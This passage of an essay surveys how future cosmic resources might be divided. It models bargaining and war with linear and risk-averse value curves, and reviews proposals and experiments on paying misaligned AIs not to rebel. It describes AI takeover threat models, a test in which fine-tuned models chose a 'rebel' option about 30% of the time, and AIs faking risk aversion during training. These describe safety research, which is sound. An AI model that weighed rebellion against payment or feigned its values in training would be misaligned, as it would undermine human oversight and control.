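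Threats can also do damage without anyone carrying them out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could then lose most of their resources to people who do. It recommends trying hard to prevent threats even if that requires sacrifices, but is unsure whether different groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or whether such a system would last. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because they fear that publicity would make threats more likely.

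### Who would oppose a large future

The galaxy division assumes that people with satiable aims won't mind if others fill the rest of the universe. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, an online essay, questions this by comparing such people to residents who oppose new housing because they fear it will spoil the neighbourhood. Existing people may likewise worry that a more crowded universe would be worse for them, and the people who would benefit from it can't vote because they don't exist yet.

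A commenter replied that self-interest gives them little reason to object. The Milky Way has enough stars for everyone alive to have a solar system, and most other galaxies are too far away to be much use to anyone here. Land on Earth might become very valuable, but its owners could sell it for vast amounts of computing power, and the buyers' rivals wouldn't lose any of the universe's resources. The commenter thought the real conflict would be about aesthetics, since some people may prefer an untouched universe to one packed with joy.

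Someone who only wants peace and quiet will be satisfied with the Milky Way, which leaves the other galaxies for people with linear aims. But someone who thinks every untouched galaxy adds as much value as the last has a linear aim too. Her conflict with people who want to fill galaxies with happy people is harder to resolve, because no hybrid can both leave a galaxy empty and fill it.

### New schemes or ordinary institutions

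People also disagree about who should own space. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whichever country or company reaches distant resources first could keep them indefinitely. They mention alternatives such as collective ownership, a ban on developing space, and equal shares for everyone, but don't endorse any of them.

Goldstein and Salib prefer ordinary property rights, even if the first to arrive keep what they find. With collective ownership, nobody has much reason to use resources well, and when ownership is divided into very small shares, a single owner can block a project that needs all the shares. They argue that the initial distribution needn't last. Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up companies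 that become too powerful.

The comparison with oil and steel is weakest when the owners have linear aims. Rockefeller's customers wanted fuel, and other companies could supply it. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with copies of herself has no reason to sell a galaxy unless the price lets her make more copies elsewhere, and inventions that make the copies cheaper won't reduce how many she wants. Markets also respond only to people who have something to spend, which leaves out the future people whose lives matter most on the total view. Goldstein and Salib point out that market efficiency means satisfying preferences, which may not increase pleasure or other goods.

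Their argument about public goods is stronger. A dictator can stay in power by paying off a few supporters, while a democratic leader needs so many votes that it is cheaper to provide things everyone can use. This is a further reason to expect democracies to fund shared goods, and it fits Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor's preference for widely shared power and taxation.

A permanent division of the galaxies fits less well with democracy. Goldstein and Salib value elections partly because voters can reverse mistakes, and they doubt that groups would want to bind themselves with agreements that AI systems enforce indefinitely. But a minority that gives up its claim to the Milky Way needs to know that a later majority won't take back the other galaxies. Constitutional rights could offer some protection, though they would have to last far longer than any constitution has.

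Goldstein and Salib also warn against aiming only for the very best futures. Suppose a small group with good values could seize power, with a 20% chance of achieving half the possible value and an 80% chance of achieving none. Liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45%. Only the coup could reach half, but its expected value is 10%. They accept that liberal institutions might achieve as little as 10% of what is physically possible, and would still choose them if no other institutions could do better.

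## When agents with linear goals would rather fight than share

A peaceful division of the future has to give each side at least as much as it expects to get by trying to take everything. People with satiable aims may accept very little, but an agent with linear goals and a good chance of winning will demand most of the universe.

### The price of peace

Suppose two agents claim the same stock of resources, and if they fight, the winner gets all of it. The first has a probability p of winning, and fighting would cost her a fraction c of what the whole stock is worth to her. If her goals are linear, fighting is worth p − c, so she accepts a guaranteed share s only if

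s ≥ p − c

If an agent with linear goals has a 70% chance of winning a fight for all the resources, and would use up the equivalent of 5% of them by fighting, the smallest share she would accept instead is 65%. A rival with linear goals who would use up the same amount would accept 25%, so they can agree on any division that gives her between 65% and 75%. The width of that range is the sum of what the two would use up by fighting. If fighting used up nothing, the only division both would accept is the one that gives her 70%.

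Overconfidence can easily rule out a deal. If both agents think they have a 60% chance of winning, each demands 55% of the resources, and they can't both get that much. With square-root returns, each would settle for about 30%.

For any value curve v that starts at zero, and leaving out the costs of fighting, the price of peace is the share for which

v(share) = p × v(everything)

The table applies this to the 10²² star systems within reach, giving the smallest number an agent would accept instead of fighting for all of them.

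| Value curve | 10% chance of winning | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10²¹ | 5 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²¹ | 9.9 × 10²¹ |
| √x | 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 9.8 × 10²¹ |
| ln(1+x) | 160 | 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Diminishing returns don't always make an agent willing to settle for a small share. On the square-root curve, an agent with an even chance of winning still wants a quarter of everything. On the logarithmic curve, the agent would accept a tiny share at even odds but would want more than half the total with a 99% chance of winning. The acceptable share stays low throughout only on the bounded curve.

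The calculation is the same whatever the agent wants to do with the resources. A total utilitarian who wants to fill the stars with happy people would demand the same share to keep the peace as an AI that wants to fill them with paperclips. She would count the deaths in a war as a loss, but even losing a whole solar system's population is only about one part in 10²² of what she could win. How she values resources wouldn't stop her from starting a war, though a moral rule against it might.

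If fighting is destructive, the smallest share she would accept instead of fighting can also depend on what her rival would do with his. Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of the resources and she has an even chance of winning. She would accept no less than 45% if she thinks his use of them is worthless. That minimum falls to 35% if she thinks his use is half as good as hers, because she then has more to lose from the destruction. It rises to 50% if she thinks his use is as bad as hers is good.

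### Gambling for control

In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first atomic bombs. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had already survived enormous losses to Germany. A third applied Bostrom's point that an AI might take gambles that people and states refuse. Offered an even chance of dominating the world or being destroyed, the United States would probably have refused, but an AI with no risk aversion and no moral rules against it might accept.

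The numbers fit this guess fairly well. A country that already controlled a quarter of the world's resources would double its expected holdings by accepting the gamble, so it should accept if its goals are linear. With square-root returns, accepting would be exactly as good as declining, and with a lower exponent it would be worse.

People were already discussing whether AIs would have linear goals by 2011, when Anna Salamon gave a talk called *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique* at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence. MIRI, the research institute where she worked at the time, lists the talk as joint work with Carl Shulman (MIRI 2014). Salamon imagined an AI that could try to escape human control, with an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperated instead, it would get a reward. An AI with linear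 goals would want 80% of the universe as its reward, while one with sharply diminishing returns might settle for very little.

Salamon argued that most goals would make an AI risk-averse. Her example was an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number.

- If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to make all the copies the AI wants. It prefers that for certain to a 10% chance of everything.
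- If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI prefers the 10% chance.
- If n is vastly larger, the AI cares most about the remote possibility of physics that gives access to far more resources. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of making 10²⁰⁰ copies outweighs anything it could do with the known universe. It therefore wants resources mainly for physics experiments, and a trillion times the resources doesn't make it a trillion times more likely to succeed.

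According to this argument, only a narrow range of goals is linear over the resources that humans and AIs would be dividing. Shulman makes the same claim in the abstract for the talk, writing that a wide variety of goals would lead to risk aversion, with few exceptions.

The argument is strongest for small n. For very large n, it relies on the AI being fanatical about tiny probabilities and on research having diminishing returns. An AI that dismissed the strange physics would be left with a goal that is linear in ordinary resources. The argument also doesn't show which goals AI developers are likely to produce, since a narrow range of possible goals could still include the ones they commonly produce.

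### Paying an AI not to rebel

Developers could also try to make AIs risk-averse. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend this as an extra protection against misaligned AIs, which have goals their developers didn't intend. An AI that only wants paperclips has little to lose by rebelling if people would otherwise modify it or shut it down. Paying it for its work would give it something to lose. If it is risk-neutral, has a 50% chance of taking over and fully trusts the offer, people would have to promise it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling, while a risk-averse AI might accept a modest wage.

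Their main example is an AI whose utility depends on its wealth in dollars, w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This is the exponential curve with k = $100. A successful rebellion would bring enormous wealth and a utility of almost 1, while a failed one would leave the AI with nothing. A 50% chance of success is therefore worth 0.5. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

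0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

The solution is x > 100 × ln(51), or just over $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. More generally, if q is the chance of payment, p the chance of a successful rebellion and α the coefficient in the exponent (here 0.01), the price is

x = (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p))

The risk-neutral AI would settle for half the universe only if it were certain to receive it. If it thought it had only a 51% chance of receiving its share, it would want 98% of the universe.

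| Chance of winning | Chance of payment | Risk-neutral AI's price | Risk-averse AI's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 20% of the universe | $22 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of the universe | $393 |
| 50% | 99% | 51% of the universe | $70 |
| 90% | 99% | 91% of the universe | $240 |
| 95% | 90% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

The $394 is the total present value of all the AI's future pay. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens or even thousands of times more, partly to allow for errors and partly because AIs may deserve fair pay. If the AI's coefficient of risk aversion were 10,000 times smaller, it would be almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, but $3.94 million would still be enough to prevent the rebellion.

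An AI can also be too risk-averse to cooperate. Suppose it could either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. The AI in the main example would cooperate, but one with a risk-aversion coefficient above about 0.07 would steal.

They chose the exponential curve because it has a ceiling and because an AI with that curve wouldn't become more willing to rebel as its savings grew. An AI with a logarithmic curve would be much less predictable. If the prize were $1 quadrillion, about $32 million would be enough to persuade it not to rebel if it fully trusted the offer, but at 51% trust it would need roughly $500 trillion.

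The exponential curve also removes a reason that other risk-averse agents could have to gamble. With other risk-averse curves, many copies of an AI might each refuse a bet but all prefer that every copy take it, because independent wins and losses would largely even out. If an agent with an exponential curve would refuse each of several independent bets, it would also refuse the whole set.

An AI that is risk-averse about its own pay needn't be timid at work. Thornley and MacAskill compare such an AI to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but take risks with the fund's because their bonuses reward it. Payment could also make an AI more useful. Suppose an AI could solve a mathematical problem that would help people control it, lowering its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would have to be paid almost 2% of the universe to solve the problem,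 while the AI in the main example would have to be paid $1.99.

All this requires the AI to be risk-averse in real resources, whatever its ultimate goal is. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training would achieve this by changing the ultimate goal. If an AI valued paperclips linearly, knew how many it could make with each dollar and acted rationally, it would be risk-neutral with money. Training it to be risk-averse must therefore change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. Mistaken beliefs and irrationality would hurt its performance elsewhere in training, so a change of goal seems most likely. But the AI could also keep its linear goal and act cautiously only during training.

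### Does trained caution carry over to high stakes?

Developers can't safely test an AI by offering it a gamble for the world, but they can offer it gambles for $100. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, which they trained only on choices with prizes up to $100. They then had it choose between options representing cooperation with humans for modest resources and rebellion for astronomical ones. The gambles spanned 98 orders of magnitude. Since no economy could supply such sums, they instructed the model to treat the dollar figures as standing for correspondingly vast resources.

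They measured how often the model chose a safe "Cooperate" option when the stakes were astronomical.

| Training method | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of risk-averse answers | 70% |
| Tie training, a related method | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers) | 39% |

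The effects were similar in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from Google and Meta. In a separate test, a model trained to score answers scored risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning 99.6% of the time, though recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A workshop abstract of the same paper gives slightly lower figures for three of the methods (65%, 67% and 46%) and reports that steering worked poorly on the Qwen and Google models. The training didn't noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge, and some of the caution carried over to gambles with computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

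This is a large change from so little training, but even the best-trained models still chose to rebel about 30% of the time. At that rate, a model with ten independent opportunities would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods aren't yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe. The models were also answering written questions about imaginary resources, which is weak evidence of how a far more capable AI would act if it could really take over.

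### Objections to relying on payment

No payment will deter an AI that thinks it is more likely to win a rebellion than to be paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to employ less powerful AIs first and have them help align later ones. This could work even if the early AIs expected a rebellion to succeed, as long as they thought payment was more likely. In an online discussion of the proposal, one critic worried that payment would just delay takeover attempts until they were more likely to succeed. Thornley replied that the delay would be valuable if people used it to buy good safety research and evidence of misalignment.

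Developers might also break their promises. They control nearly everything an AI sees, so it may struggle to tell a real offer from a test, and users may make false offers too. Society could change so much that nobody honours a payment due in ten years. Thornley and MacAskill's main answer is to pay AIs regularly, during training and afterwards. Companies could also make public commitments, keep some channels free of false offers, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to pay. Small payments help because a promise of a few hundred dollars is easier for an AI to believe than a promise of half the universe.

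Paying for research is harder when nobody can yet judge its quality, since the AI could do bad work and collect the same wage. Thornley and MacAskill propose a bonus that people would pay once they could evaluate the work. If that took five years, the $394 would rise to about $633 at the same discount rate. The bonus would give the AI a reason to help people survive and to do work they would eventually approve of.

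Another critic argued that the developers are a continuing danger to the AI, since each year they might fail to protect its savings. Over a long enough period, this risk could outweigh that of a single escape attempt. Thornley answered that the AI in the example cares about little beyond its next $400, so it would worry more about losing its pay in the near term. That answer depends on the AI's utility curve bending very sharply. The AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller would care about its next $4 million, which would take years to earn at $1,000 a day.

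An ambitious AI could also pretend to be risk-averse during training because it expects to gain more later. Thornley and MacAskill concede that their method would probably fail against an AI that was already pretending. They think such pretence is less likely than with other kinds of training, because a simple preference for safe gambles might take hold before an AI understood its situation well enough to pretend. In an earlier experiment they cite, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose cautiously between gambles.

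In the forum thread *risk averse ais*, a reader doubted that anyone could choose a superintelligent AI's preferences. If people could make it pursue paperclips cautiously, the reader asked, why couldn't they stop it from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips? The best answer is that caution is easier to train for. Almost any ultimate goal will do if the AI's returns to resources diminish fast enough, and trainers can calculate exactly which gamble it should choose. It is harder for them to check whether it has followed complicated instructions or has good values.

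If a small wage can buy an AI's cooperation, an outsider might buy it too. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay it anything, it will prefer the developers' offer even if the outsider promises the whole universe.

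Threats are harder to deal with, because exponential utility has an upper limit but no lower one. Suppose the AI values blue paperclips and dislikes red ones just as much, with a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is now the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. A one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips lowers its expected utility by about 5, while no number of blue ones can raise it by more than 1. Thornley thought developers would usually have more influence than an outsider making threats, since they can watch the AI more closely and respond more reliably to what it does. The critic answered that developers couldn't undo a vast harm and wouldn't threaten one themselves.

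An AI with this extreme fear of bad outcomes can still prefer to cooperate, even if controlling the world would let it prevent them. Suppose there is an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A successful rebellion would prevent it, so rebelling at even odds would leave a 10% chance of the catastrophe. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but in 51% of the cases where the catastrophe happens, the AI would also have been paid enough to make 394 blue paperclips. On the exponential curve, that is enough to remove 98% of the harm. The chance of a catastrophe without this offset is therefore 9.8%, and the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

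The same curve would be dangerous in an AI that cared only about human welfare. Thornley and MacAskill warn that such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny risk of something worse, much as the cautious donor did in Pettigrew's example. They therefore advise companies not to give this kind of risk aversion to an AI whose only goal is to maximise welfare, and to aim for AIs that follow instructions within firm rules.

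A different objection is that failed rebellions might be useful as warnings. A risk-neutral AI with almost nothing to gain from cooperating would attempt a takeover even at poor odds. If it failed, people might take the danger far more seriously than if an AI had quietly accepted money to reveal its goals. Thornley replied that such an attempt would carry a real chance of losing control, perhaps more than 1%, and that people might dismiss a failure as an isolated malfunction. Deals could also produce public evidence. Anyone with access to a misaligned, risk-averse AI could give it $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, promise not to punish it, and see whether it spent the money on something else. The critic still thought a failed takeover would be much more convincing, but said that risk-averse AIs would probably be better overall, perhaps with some risk-neutral ones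 kept for experiments.
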